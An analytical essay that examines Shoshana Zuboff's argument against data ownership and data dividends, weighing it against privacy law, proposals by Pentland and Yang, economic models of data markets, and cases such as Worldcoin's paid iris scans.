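# Shoshana Zuboff's case against data ownership and payment for data

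## What Zuboff says is taken, and the proposals to let people own or sell it

Companies that offer free online services, especially Google and Facebook, earn most of their money from advertising, which they target using records of what people do. Some reformers want people to own those records or companies to pay for them. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, thinks this would entrench the practice it is meant to cure. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she describes surveillance capitalism, her name for an economic order that claims human experience as free raw material for data, predictions and sales. She wants democracies to abolish the taking of that experience.

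### From a post to a prediction

Suppose a woman posts a photograph on Facebook with the caption "New apartment at last!!!" She means it as news for her friends, but the company also treats the episode as material, which it first turns into data. In *Caveat Usor*, a 2020 book chapter, Zuboff compares this step with three older inventions that the economic historian Karl Polanyi described, by which capitalism turned human life into labor, nature into real estate and exchange into money. Each brought into the market something that had been outside it. The company does the same with private experience, which it declares free for the taking.

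Facebook needs part of the data to run and improve the service. It must know who the woman's friends are to show them the photograph, and it can use their clicks to decide which photograph to show them next. Zuboff's complaint is about the rest, which the company keeps for its predictive value and which she calls behavioral surplus. This surplus may have little to do with what the woman meant to tell anyone. In *'The goal is to automate us'*, an interview with Naughton (2019), Zuboff says that companies draw predictive value from the exclamation points in a post as well as from its content. In an essay for the *New York Times*, Zuboff (2020) adds the color saturation of a photograph and the stoop of a person's shoulders.

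Anyone can see the three exclamation points under the photograph, but the woman's friends cannot see the company compare her caption with millions of others. From that comparison, the company might learn, say, that people who write this way after a move buy furniture within the month. The company also has sources other than the post. If she had looked for the apartment on Realtor.com, Facebook might have known about the move before her friends did. Zuboff cites tests by the *Wall Street Journal* in which data revealing users' interest in particular properties went from Realtor.com to Facebook without the users' knowledge. She calls this hidden, growing body of data and inferences the shadow text.

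Companies use the data they take to make predictions. Zuboff (2019), in *It's not that we've failed to rein in Facebook and Google*, quotes a leaked Facebook document about a machine-learning system that takes in trillions of data points a day and makes more than six million predictions a second. The document also describes a service called "loyalty prediction", which identifies people likely to leave a brand so that the advertiser can reach them before they do. For example, it could identify a woman who has just moved and may be about to change her internet provider.

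The last step is sale, in what Zuboff calls human futures markets, where businesses pay for predictions of what people will do. A furniture chain that advertises on Facebook pays it to show an advertisement to people who are likely to respond. Facebook makes the predictions and keeps them, so the chain does not normally receive the woman's data or a forecast that names her.

Zuboff dates this arrangement to Google around 2001. Under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash, the company began using its logs of user behavior, once known as "data exhaust", to predict which advertisements people would click. By the time it went public in 2004, she told Naughton, its revenues had risen by 3,590 percent. That figure covers all of Google's revenue, in years when its search engine was also gaining users quickly, so it doesn't show how much of the growth came from surplus. Her distinction between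 improvement and surplus is also less clear than her definition suggests, since Facebook can use the same click to rank photographs and to choose an advertisement. Her broader account does not depend on either point.

Zuboff (2019) argues in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that surveillance capitalism is an economic creation, not a requirement of the technology, and that democracies may debate, restrain or outlaw it. This leaves open what kind of law they should write.

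### What owning data would mean

Lawyers usually treat ownership as a bundle of powers. The owner of a house can keep others out, rent it, sell it and leave it to her children. Data ownership would give the woman with the new apartment the same powers over information about herself.

She normally owns the copyright in the photograph already, and she licenses it to Facebook for nothing by accepting the company's terms. But copyright does not cover the fact that she moved, the hour at which she posted or her habits of punctuation. No one owns individual facts like these under American or European law, and Facebook controls them because it holds them.

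The two privacy laws that dominate the debate are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which took effect in January 2020. Both give people rights over data about themselves, but not ownership rights.

| Power | Data ownership | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep others from using the data | Yes | In part: a company needs consent or another legal ground, such as a contract or its "legitimate interests" | In part: a company may collect data after giving notice, but the person can forbid it to sell them |
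| Charge for their use | Yes | No right to payment; the person can withdraw consent at any time | No right to payment, though companies may offer it |
| Sell them for good | Yes | No: the rights stay with the person | No: a contract that waives the rights is void |
| Leave them to heirs | Yes | No, though member states may make rules for the data of the dead | No provision |
| See and delete what a company holds | Only if the law adds it | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions |

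Zuboff twice writes of "privacy law's call for 'data ownership'", in the July 2019 essay and again in *Caveat Usor*. That phrase is wrong about both the GDPR and California's law. The GDPR's preamble says people should have control of their own personal data, which is different from owning it, and a 2019 EU directive on digital services says personal data cannot be considered a commodity. California's law comes closer to creating a market. It defines the sale of data, lets people block it, and expressly allows companies to pay people for the collection or sale of their information, but it doesn't make people owners of their data.

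The error matters because the GDPR and the CCPA, like Zuboff's own remedy, give people rights they cannot sign away. She proposes inalienable epistemic rights, which are rights to know one's own experience and to decide who else may know it. She told Naughton that the GDPR was "a good start".

In 2019 Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana introduced the Own Your Own Data Act, which would have given people a property right in the data they generate on the internet, and legislators in Oregon considered a bill to make health information the patient's property. Neither bill passed. Zuboff is therefore arguing against real proposals for reform, not existing privacy law.

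### The one proposal she names

Zuboff's essays from 2019 to 2021 attack kinds of proposals without naming the people who make them. In one, she calls data ownership an individual solution to a problem that needs collective ones. She told Naughton it was like bargaining over a child's working hours. In the *New York Times*, she attacks the belief that privacy is a private bargain in which people trade a bit of information for a bit of service. Her example is Delta Air Lines, which reported that 98 percent of its nearly 25,000 weekly customers at an Atlanta terminal had agreed to facial recognition, which saved them an average of two seconds each at boarding.

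In her book, Zuboff discusses and rejects the "New Deal on Data" of Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its index has no entry for the computer scientist Jaron Lanier or the law professor Eric Posner, who had both argued before 2019 that companies should pay people for data.

Pentland advocates privacy, though his own research has tracked people closely. In one project he and a doctoral student, Nathan Eagle, gave 100 students and faculty at MIT phones with special software. From the records they could predict with up to 90 percent accuracy where a person was likely to be, and what they would be doing, within the hour. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *Data Capitalism*, the writer Evgeny Morozov traces the phrase "New Deal on Data" to a 2009 paper presented at Davos, and describes the plan as formal property rights in the data people produce,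 at no public cost. In that paper, Pentland based his idea of ownership on the English common law rights to possess, use and dispose of a thing. A company would hold a person's data much as a bank holds deposits, and the person could withdraw it. He also wanted collection to be opt-in.

Zuboff's main objection is that Pentland favors individual ownership of data but never questions the ubiquitous conversion of people's lives into data. She adds that he means ownership as an incentive, and quotes his forecast of "greater profitability as people become more comfortable sharing data." Pentland also expects enterprising businesses to displace what he calls the "steal-all-your-data paradigm" by offering consumers a better deal. Zuboff replies that he leaves out power, politics and law, including the incumbents' control of the shadow text.

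Zuboff's main objection is too strong as it stands. Someone who must agree before collection starts can also refuse, and her passage on Pentland's New Deal on Data does not mention the opt-in rule. Her point about incentives is harder to answer, because Pentland forecasts that people who owned their data would share more of it. In *Building the New Economy*, Pentland, Lipton and Hardjono (2021) still advocate "user-centric data ownership".

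### Who would pay, for what, and how much

Pentland left the price to the market, whereas politicians began by proposing payments. In his February 2019 State of the State address, Gavin Newsom, the new governor of California, said that consumers should share in the wealth that companies create from their data, and that he had asked his staff to develop a "data dividend". He did not say who would pay it, on what basis, or how much, and no statute followed.

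Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, included a plank called "data as a property right" in his platform. Most of it covered rights familiar from the GDPR: to know what companies collect, to opt out, to demand deletion and to take a copy elsewhere. It added that people who waived these rights and let a company use their data should receive a share of the value, but Yang did not say how much.

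In June 2020, after he had left the race, he tried to get the money without waiting for a new law. His Data Dividend Project invited people to sign up online and proposed to act for them under the CCPA, which lets a person appoint an agent to exercise some of the rights it grants. Facebook loses almost nothing when one user refuses, but a million refusals at once might make the company negotiate, and the project aimed to sign up a million members. It was an early attempt at a data union, a body that bargains with companies over data on behalf of many people.

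No large platform is known to have paid the project's members for their data. Yang had little to bargain with, because the CCPA does not require companies to pay. The strongest right it gave people in 2020 was to forbid the sale of their data, and Facebook and Google maintained that they did not sell data. Their claim had some merit. As the furniture chain's advertisement shows, they sell access to people and keep the data that help choose them. In November 2020, California's voters extended the right to forbid sales to cover some sharing of data for advertising.

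"Data dividend" can also mean a tax whose proceeds go to everyone, and Newsom's speech fits either meaning. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposed such a tax in 2018. He thought a levy of about 5 percent on the revenue of companies that rely heavily on data could give every American adult around $400 a year. People who are paid for their data earn money only by sharing them, but Hughes's plan would send the same check to the woman with the new apartment and to someone who had never opened a Facebook account. Such a dividend requires no property right and does not pay people for their consent, so Zuboff's complaint about incentives to share does not apply to it, although it would give the public a stake in the industry's revenue.

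More recent schemes concern the text, images and speech that companies use to train AI. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue a company for using their personal data or copyrighted works in training without their express prior consent. The bill sets no price, but people could charge companies for their consent. That year an app called Neon paid users 30 cents a minute for recordings of their calls to other users, up to $30 a day, and sold the recordings to AI companies. It went offline in September 2025, after TechCrunch reporters found that users could access other people's phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

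Larger sums have gone to those who hold content in bulk. Reddit licensed its users' posts to Google in 2024 for a reported $60 million a year, and the users got no share. Book authors did better when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over works it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors and publishers had the enforceable property right that Yang wanted for everyone. But the judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which needs no license, so the money was for the piracy and not the training.

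## Why Zuboff says that owning data legitimizes taking it

Pentland, Yang and the company behind Neon disagreed about who should set the price of a person's data, but all assumed it could have one. Zuboff thinks this assumption already concedes too much. In 2019 she asked Naughton what good it does to own data that should never have existed. She compared bargaining over ownership with negotiating the working hours of a seven-year-old, which leaves the objection to child labor unanswered.

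She doesn't set her argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Companies turn people's private experience into data without their permission, and this is theft.
2. A contract that settles who owns a thing, or what it costs, presupposes that people may trade it.
3. Anyone who bargains over the ownership or price of data therefore accepts that companies may turn experience into data.
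4. A society should stop a theft, not come to terms with it.
5. So the law should forbid the taking. It should not give people property in the data or pay them for it.

Zuboff (2021), in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, applies this argument to payment, attacking "schemes to buy our acquiescence with (minimal) payments for data". She says companies like to see people absorbed in the details of a property contract, because those people then forget that the companies' claim to the data is illegitimate. If she is right, the size of the payment hardly matters, since a generous one would legitimize the taking as surely as a small one. Low wages were likewise not the main thing wrong with child labor in mills.

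### Stealing what nobody owns

Theft normally means taking someone else's property. Nobody owns the fact that the woman in the earlier example has moved, so Facebook does not legally steal anything when it records the move. If Zuboff means "theft" literally, the woman must already have had some property in her experience, which is roughly what advocates of data ownership believe. Zuboff can avoid this problem by replacing "theft" with "wrongful taking", which makes her argument sound less heated but otherwise changes it little. An act can wrong people badly without taking anything they own, as when a landlord secretly films his tenants in the bathroom.

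The step from ownership to acceptance is weaker. A woman who proves that she owns a stolen painting shows that the thief had no right to take it, and she can demand it back. Likewise, if people legally owned data about themselves, a company that had collected it without asking would be in the thief's position.

Zuboff's argument works better against payment without a right to refuse than against data ownership, the proposal she names. In her 2020 chapter she objects to all discussions that "begin with existing data flows", and some proposals do begin there. In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing until its owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it if they then pay a sum set by a court or legislature. A data dividend without a right to refuse works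 like a liability rule and does accept the taking, since the company takes the data and pays afterwards. Ownership with a real power to refuse does not accept it.

Paying people after their data has been taken need not legitimize the taking, if the money is damages and not a price. Since 2008 Illinois has forbidden companies to collect a scan of someone's face without written consent, or to sell or otherwise profit from the scan. Facebook scanned users' photographs to suggest whom they should tag, and users in Illinois sued. The company agreed to pay $650 million, which gave each person who claimed several hundred dollars. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the system down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and uncertainty about regulation, so the lawsuit may not have caused the shutdown, but the payments did not entrench the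 practice.

Zuboff could reply that her point is about politics, not logic. Once people get checks for their data, they will want the checks to continue, and lawmakers who have set the terms of the trade will think they have dealt with the problem. This argument is more plausible, but it is a forecast and needs evidence. The evidence she offers is the companies' attitude. In June 2019 Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, told the BBC that democratic politicians should write new rules for the industry. Zuboff answered that such companies can tolerate talk of data ownership because their business would stay intact if people owned the data they had handed over and the companies kept the predictions.

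This argument has some merit. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in April 2018 that users own the information they put on Facebook, and he gave up nothing by saying so. But in March 2019 he also called for more countries to adopt rules like the GDPR, which Zuboff considers a good start. If a company's approval counts against a reform, it also counts against the GDPR.

The measures that companies fight are a better guide to what threatens them. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask people before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Facebook had bought full-page newspaper advertisements opposing the plan, and in February 2022 its parent company, Meta, estimated that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Apple's prompt let people refuse tracking before it started, but it didn't pay them or give them ownership of their data. Data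 ownership would threaten Facebook only if it came with that power to refuse.

### Going upstream

Zuboff herself wants something close to refusal before collection. She calls arguments over the privacy, portability or price of existing data "downstream". She would intervene upstream, where companies turn experience into data, and "end the data collection operations of commercial surveillance".

The legal basis would be epistemic rights, which concern who knows about a person's life, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. In Zuboff's view, people have privacy because these rights let them choose what others learn about them. Her main example is Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard who had resolved the foreclosure of his home. Years later, Google searches for his name still led to a notice about it. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his favor and recognized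 what people now call the right to be forgotten. Google's Eric Schmidt saw a conflict between that right and the public's right to know, but Zuboff sees only a right to know, which the court took from Google and gave to the man whose past it concerned.

Zuboff thinks the law contains few epistemic rights because people did not need them until recently, just as no statute protects the right to yawn because nobody has threatened it. Now that companies can read people's faces in the street, she wants a law that stops them from claiming a face, analyzing it, or selling anything they compute from it. She would still allow data collection that is tied to fundamental rights and serves the needs of people and communities, which presumably includes hospital records.

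On the demand side, Zuboff would ban human futures markets. She points out that democracies already outlaw markets in organs and babies, and that they outlawed the slave trade even where whole economies depended on it. The furniture chain could still advertise on Facebook, but it could not pay to reach the people Facebook expects to buy a sofa. The ban would also protect people who click "agree" without reading, because companies would have less reason to collect data they could not turn into sales.

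Both bans need more precise definitions than Zuboff gives them. In July 2019 she wanted to outlaw the "secret theft" of experience, and in a November 2021 essay for the *New York Times*, Zuboff (2021) still defines surveillance capitalism by "secret extraction". But in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About*, she wants to outlaw extraction on a massive scale, whether or not it is secret. Neon told its users that it was recording them, so it could keep operating under a ban on secret extraction, but a ban on large-scale extraction might shut it down.

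The ban on human futures markets has a similar problem with credit scores, which are predictions of people's behavior that lenders were buying long before Google existed. In the United States, the First Amendment is another obstacle. Vermont once required pharmacies to get a doctor's consent before selling records of what that doctor prescribed, which drug companies used to tailor their sales pitches. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck the law down as a restriction on speech.

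Europe has gone further by restricting specific practices. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security cameras, which is an upstream rule in Zuboff's sense. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. Both laws regulate the business without abolishing it.

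Zuboff wants surveillance capitalism abolished, and her recent statements are firmer about it. In *Surveillance capitalism or democracy*, Zuboff (2022) argues that a society cannot have both. In December 2025 she told El País that artificial intelligence is surveillance capitalism "continuing to evolve and expand", and that regulation is "just a step along the way" to abolition. In *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, Zuboff (2026) returns to child labor and slavery as practices that societies abolished because of the harm they did to people. The essay opens in November 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, gave her a prize in Berlin and promised that new technologies would never mean new values. Zuboff now looks to national leaders as well. The headline of ElHuffPost's *Shoshana Zuboff, profesora emérita de Harvard* (2026) quotes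 her as saying that Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, may have understood the democratic emergency better than any other current leader.

Profile Books has listed a longer statement by Zuboff (2027), a new book that doesn't yet have a title, for March 18, and says that democracies need "new institutions, rights, and laws". A 360-page book by Zuboff, *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, is already available to Russian readers. Pobedonostsev (2025) reviews it in *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism*.

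### The seven-year-old in the mill

If regulation is a step toward abolition, the comparison with child labor needs some care, because Britain did negotiate children's hours. The Factory Act of 1833 allowed children from nine to twelve to work nine hours a day in a textile mill, and those from thirteen to seventeen to work twelve. But it barred children under nine from every textile mill except silk mills, instead of just limiting their hours.

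Some reformers of the time feared what Zuboff fears. The Ten Hours Movement wanted a ten-hour day for everyone under eighteen, hoping this would keep mills from running longer for adults, and its leaders saw the government's act as a way to head them off. The next bargain partly supports their suspicion. In 1844 Parliament cut the younger children's day to six and a half hours, but the same act lowered the minimum age from nine to eight. These "half-timers", who divided the day between mill and school, continued until the Education Act of 1918 ended the system. Families had come to rely on their wages, and Lancashire's cotton unions were still resisting a higher minimum age in the 1900s.

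But the 1833 act created the first factory inspectors. Parliament had limited children's hours in cotton mills in 1819 without appointing any, and mill owners largely ignored the limit. The four new inspectors reported on accidents and evasions, and one of them, Leonard Horner, spent much of the next quarter-century pressing for stricter laws. A ban on child labor would have needed inspectors too. Clark Nardinelli, an economic historian, argued in 1980 that rising incomes and new machinery did more than the acts to take children out of the mills. If he is right, regulation had little effect, in either direction, on when child labor ended.

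I would not draw a general rule from this, and the report's question doesn't need one.

The history of child labor does offer some support for Zuboff's case against paying people for data. The half-time system lasted partly because poor families drew an income from it, and payments for data could create the same kind of dependence. But limits on children's hours helped where they came with an outright ban for the youngest and officials to enforce it. Zuboff can't hold that regulating a practice always legitimizes it, because in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* she counts laws on child labor, wages and hours among the great inventions of the last century.

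The comparison is also imperfect because a child of seven cannot consent to factory work, whereas an adult can decide to show her friends a photograph. Zuboff would answer that adults do not really consent either. She cites legal scholars in London who found that the buyer of a single Nest thermostat, a Google product, would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. Their finding is a good reason to distrust the consent people give now, but a weaker reason to distrust their answer to a plain question asked in advance, such as Apple's.

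### Giving and selling

Zuboff leaves people free to decide whether to share their experience, with whom and for what purpose, so it is not obvious why they may not share it for money. She answers this when discussing Amazon's facial recognition software, which the company says can detect fear. She writes that her feelings are not for sale, and that they are in fact "unsale-able because they are inalienable".

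This confuses her fear with a record of it. Her fear is inalienable in the sense that it cannot leave her, but then Amazon cannot steal it either. Amazon gets a record of her fear, and people often sell records of their experience. Memoirists do it for a living, and Nielsen has long paid households to let it record what they watch on television.

A better defense starts from her own comparison with organs. American law has forbidden the sale of kidneys since 1984, but a healthy person may give one to a stranger. In 1987 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin used the term market-inalienability for rules that let people give something away but not sell it. The law could likewise let the woman share her photograph and forbid Facebook to pay her for it without contradiction. It would still need a reason for the rule. With kidneys, the usual reason is the effect of money on people who badly need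 it, and that worry depends on who would sell.

Another objection to payment is that someone who sells her clicks, unlike a memoirist, does not know what she is revealing. She cannot judge the price without knowing what a company can work out from her data. This supports strict rules on what a buyer may do with data more clearly than it supports a ban on payment. Opinion surveys do not settle the matter. In a 2015 survey that Zuboff cites, 91 percent of Americans rejected a discount as a fair exchange for the collection of their information, but the question specified collection "without my knowing", so they were rejecting secrecy at least as much as payment.

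Zuboff's rule against selling data protects people only once her rule against taking it is in force. Facebook pays nothing for most of the data it takes. If a legislature banned payments first, the company would keep taking data, and the law would guarantee it a price of zero.

### Ownership without the right to sell

Suppose a law gave the woman ownership of data about herself but no power to sell them, charge for them or leave them to her heirs. She could still refuse or allow others access, so her ownership would look very much like an epistemic right. Besides property and liability rules, Calabresi and Melamed described inalienable entitlements like this one, which the holder may not transfer even to a willing buyer.

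The best reply on Zuboff's behalf is that ownership and epistemic rights protect different things. Someone can own a record only after it exists, while an epistemic right applies to the act of finding out. The law treats the body similarly. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to do one thing, and the surgeon cannot sell that permission to a colleague. We can explain why cutting her without consent is wrong without saying that she owns her body. An epistemic right could also cover what a company infers about someone from other people's data, which that person would not own.

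That wider reach also creates a difficulty, because a right to decide who may know about one's life would, if taken literally, bind a gossiping neighbor and a biographer as well as Facebook. The Costeja González case offers one possible limit. The Spanish data protection agency let *La Vanguardia*, the Barcelona newspaper that first published the foreclosure notice, keep it online, but Google had to remove the link from searches for Costeja González's name.

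## Whether ownership would reach the predictions, and who would sell

Zuboff also has two practical objections to data ownership, which would matter even to someone who sees nothing wrong with selling data. The first is that people would own the wrong thing, since they might come to own the data they gave Facebook but would "never own those 6m predictions produced each second". The second is that the sellers would mostly be poor.

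### Owning a prediction

Facebook published the figure of six million predictions a second on its engineering blog in May 2016, before the leaked document Zuboff takes it from was written. That is about 520 billion predictions a day, or nearly 500 for each of the 1.1 billion people who then used Facebook daily. A guess about whether someone will click on a particular advertisement is useless a moment later, and hardly anyone would want to own such guesses one by one. The woman with the new apartment might instead want to know that Facebook has marked her as a likely buyer of furniture, to make it stop, or to get a share of what the furniture chain pays.

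California's CCPA gives consumers a right to know the personal information a company has about them, including inferences it draws to build a profile of their preferences, behavior or attitudes. In *Opinion No. 20-303*, California's attorney general and one of his deputies, Bonta and Lee (2022), concluded that this right covers inferences a company makes itself. A company that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel, and then deletes it, has nothing to disclose. But if it labels her a "homeowner" or a "likely voter", it must tell her when she asks, even if it worked this out from public records. Courts usually give such opinions weight but need not follow them.

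The CCPA's other rights help her less. The right to know, as Bonta and Lee point out, covers what a company has collected *about* a person, but the right to delete covers only what it has collected *from* her, so she may be able to read the label without being able to have it deleted. The company can also keep its algorithm secret. European law does more to stop the profiling, since the GDPR lets people object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then end it. But the GDPR's right to take one's data to another company covers only data the person provided, the same limit Zuboff expects ownership to have.

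A legislature that wanted people to own predictions about themselves could start from California's definition. Ownership of the model that makes the predictions would be harder to assign. Facebook's forecast about the woman depends on patterns in millions of other people's posts, and she has no better claim to those patterns than any other user. Zuboff is right that individual ownership doesn't work for the model, but the law can control a model without assigning ownership of it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled its users about facial recognition, delete the models it had trained on their pictures.

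Royalties would give people some of the money but not the predictions. Jaron Lanier proposed in 2013 that people should earn royalties when data they created later benefit others. Malwarebytes' *'Data as property' promises fix for privacy problems, but could deepen inequality* (2019) discusses his idea alongside Yang's plan. A songwriter earns money from a film that uses her song, though she owns no part of the film. But royalties would not let the woman stop a prediction, and someone would have to work out how much her three exclamation points had contributed to it.

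### Why the price falls

Even if the law gave people ownership of their data and of every prediction about them, with a real power to refuse, they might still sell for almost nothing, because one person's data reveal a good deal about other people.

Suppose A and B are neighbors with similar lives. Each would lose $10 if a company knew everything about her, and each one's data reveal 90 percent of what there is to know about the other. If A expects B not to sell, she wants at least $10 for her data. But if she expects B to sell, she will lose $9 whatever she does, and selling her own data adds only $1 to that loss, so she accepts $1. B reasons the same way, so the company pays $2 in total and the neighbors together lose $20 from what it learns.

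Each neighbor ends up $9 worse off than if both had refused, but neither would do better by refusing alone. The company can also start the sales itself by offering A $10, which covers her loss whatever B does, and then buying B's data for $1. If the data are worth $15 to the company, this $11 purchase still leaves the company and the two neighbors $5 worse off in total.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, work out the general case. They measure what a platform learns about a person by how much its error in predicting her shrinks. Let *r* be the error that remains once the platform has everyone else's data, and let *v* be the value she puts on her privacy. The lowest price she will accept is then:

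price = *v* × *r*² / (1 + *r*)

If other people's data reveal nothing about her, and her own characteristics vary by a standard amount, *r* is 1 and she can charge half of *v*. If there is one other seller exactly like her, *r* falls to a half and her price to a sixth of *v*. With 99 such sellers, *r* is a hundredth and her price is about one ten-thousandth of *v*. Real people are never exactly alike, but Facebook can compare her with billions of others.

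The low price also leads to sales that should not happen. In the model, the platform values information about a person at 1, so anyone whose *v* is above 1 should keep her data. Yet the platform can profitably buy from two people who are exactly alike as long as *v* is below 4. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Closing the market can leave society better off when people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a lot. In one of their examples, with two groups of ten, a slight resemblance between the groups is enough to make closing the market better.

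This is a more serious objection to data ownership than Zuboff's point about predictions, because it holds even when people own their data and may refuse to sell it. It is also a problem for Zuboff's own remedy, epistemic rights. If people may waive these rights for themselves, B's consent exposes A whether or not anyone pays B. To protect A, the law would have to restrict what companies may infer about A from B's data, even if B consents.

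The model also doesn't support ending all trade in data. In its best outcome, many people still share their data, and only those whose data would reveal too much about others hold back. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest having an intermediary remove what each person's data reveal about other people before the platform receives the data. A and B could also agree to hold out together, which is the economic argument for data unions.

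### The economic case for ownership

Many economists have worried that companies share too little data, and this concern leads Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, to favor ownership by consumers. Many companies can use the same data at once without depleting them. Tesla and Waymo can both learn from the same mile of driving, whereas a battery can power only one car at a time. But a company that owns data may hoard them for fear that a rival will use them to overtake it, and it may also not respect its customers' privacy enough.

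Consumers who owned the data would have no rivals to fear, so they would weigh their privacy against the money and sell to many companies at once. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical examples, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome under a broad range of assumptions. A law that sharply limited companies' use of data would protect privacy, but it could do even more harm than companies' hoarding. Jones and Tonetti's example is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer, which would improve if its makers could train it on images from every hospital instead of one network.

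Jones and Tonetti's result depends on consumers being unable to commit to selling to only one company. If they could, a company might pay for exclusive use and hoard the data as before. The model also leaves out companies that use data to charge some customers more or to refuse insurance to people in poor health. *Is data nonrivalrous*, from the CGO, a research center at Utah State University, adds that the model breaks down if each company can learn only from its own customers, as might happen if Tesla's data were too unusual to combine with Waymo's.

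Jones and Tonetti also assume that each consumer's sale affects only her own privacy, so the problem of A and B does not arise. This assumption hardly matters for skin cancer, since few people mind if a neighbor's mole helps a computer recognize melanoma, but it matters a great deal for the furniture chain, which wants to identify the particular person who will buy a sofa. Jones and Tonetti therefore make a good case for owning data that companies use to learn about diseases or roads, but a much weaker one for the data that Zuboff mainly writes about.

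### What a dividend would pay

The simplest data dividend would divide a share of a company's profit equally among its users. Meta (2026) reported a profit of $60.5 billion for 2025 and an average of 3.58 billion daily users that December. Each user would get $1.69 for the year if Meta paid out a tenth of its profit, and $16.89 if it paid out all of it. A one-time tax charge made profit unusually low that year. Without the charge, the full payout would have been about $21 per user.

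Americans could claim more if Meta divided the money by the region where it was earned. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook took in about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, compared with $13 worldwide. An American's share of the tenth would then be about $9 a year. Hughes's proposed dividend was much larger because he would have taxed the revenue of many companies and paid only Americans.

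This arithmetic shows what Meta could afford to pay, not what anyone's data are worth. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Malwarebytes that dividing a company's advertising revenue by its number of users does not give the value of a user's data. Meta's profit also depends on its engineers, its servers and its lack of close rivals. Sellers may also value their data far above any market price. Tsukayama said that a company might buy her location for a penny, but that no sum would make her comfortable selling it.

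Many advocates would rather pay people according to how much their data improve a company's AI. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated such payments with ten datasets on subjects such as income, heart disease and product reviews. They trained models on each dataset and estimated how much worse a model would do without each item. They then tried different rules for converting these estimates into payments, and measured how unequal the payments were on the Gini index, which runs from 0, when everyone gets the same, to 100, when one person gets everything. For comparison, incomes in the United States score 39.

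One rule raised all the scores by the same amount, so that none was negative. It paid nearly everyone the same when each person had supplied one item. A second rule paid nothing for items that made the model worse. A third paid for any large effect, good or bad, because a misleading item can help engineers find a fault. Under the second and third rules, the index sometimes reached about 80. With the income data, the third rule gave the median man 2.5 times as much as the median woman, though sex was not a factor in the rule.

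Vincent and colleagues also tested how accurate the estimates were. The estimated effect of removing an item had a correlation of 0.93 with the true effect for the simplest models, but only 0.24 for a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI. This is a problem for Lanier's royalties too, because a company cannot pay people accurately for their data if it cannot measure what the data contributed.

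### Five dollars for a face

Payments this small would mean little to most people in rich countries, so Zuboff fears an "epistemic underclass" of people who sell because they need the money. Her example comes from Atlanta, where contractors working for Google offered people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces, the *New York Daily News* reported in October 2019. Google wanted more dark-skinned faces so that its new phone would recognize them reliably. Former workers said their managers had sent them to find homeless people and told them to hide that they were recording. Google suspended the work.

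Much of what was wrong in Atlanta was deception, which data ownership would not permit. Someone who thinks she is playing a game with a phone has not agreed to sell data about her face. But one of the former workers said the team looked for homeless people because they were unlikely to talk to the press. People in that position would also find it hard to enforce a property right against Google.

Honest offers raise the problem too. Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Malwarebytes that parents who struggle to feed their families would agree to sell before hearing the price, because "they cannot afford to say no." In *We Talked to Andrew Yang. Here's How He'd Fix the Internet*, from the *New York Times* newsletter The Privacy Project, an interviewer raised a similar objection. Yang replied that people would be less desperate if everyone received the $1,000 a month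 he proposed, and that sharing one's private life was a personal choice. His first answer depends on a basic income that Congress has not passed. Yang also conceded that some people's data are worth more than others'. Advertisers generally pay more to reach people with money to spend, so the poor, who might sell most readily, might also earn the least.

The largest test so far is World, formerly Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It scans people's irises to give them a digital proof that they are human, and has rewarded them with its own cryptocurrency. In Kenya in 2023 the reward was worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50, nearly half the monthly minimum wage for a laborer in Nairobi. Crowds lined up at a convention center there, and many people told reporters they had come for the money. The government suspended the scans that August. In May 2025 Kenya's High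 Court ruled that World had collected the data unlawfully and gave it seven days to delete the data. The court found that World had not properly assessed the risks and had induced people's consent by offering cryptocurrency.

Brazil's data protection authority took a narrower approach in January 2025, when it barred World's operating company from paying for iris scans. It reasoned that money could interfere with free consent, especially when people are in need. Brazilians could still give World a scan for free. Zuboff wants this kind of inalienability for everyone, and Brazil shows that a regulator can apply it to one kind of data without abolishing the whole business. The decision also denied payment to people who wanted it, some of whom may have fully understood the bargain.

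Defenders of payment reply that the poor already give up their data for nothing. If Facebook takes the same data either way, a poor user is better off with $1.69 than without it. The difference between those who can afford privacy and those who cannot also already exists without data ownership. In November 2023 Meta began charging Europeans from €9.99 a month to use Facebook and Instagram without ads, while those who did not pay had to accept personalized ads. The European Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for failing to offer a free version that used less personal data.

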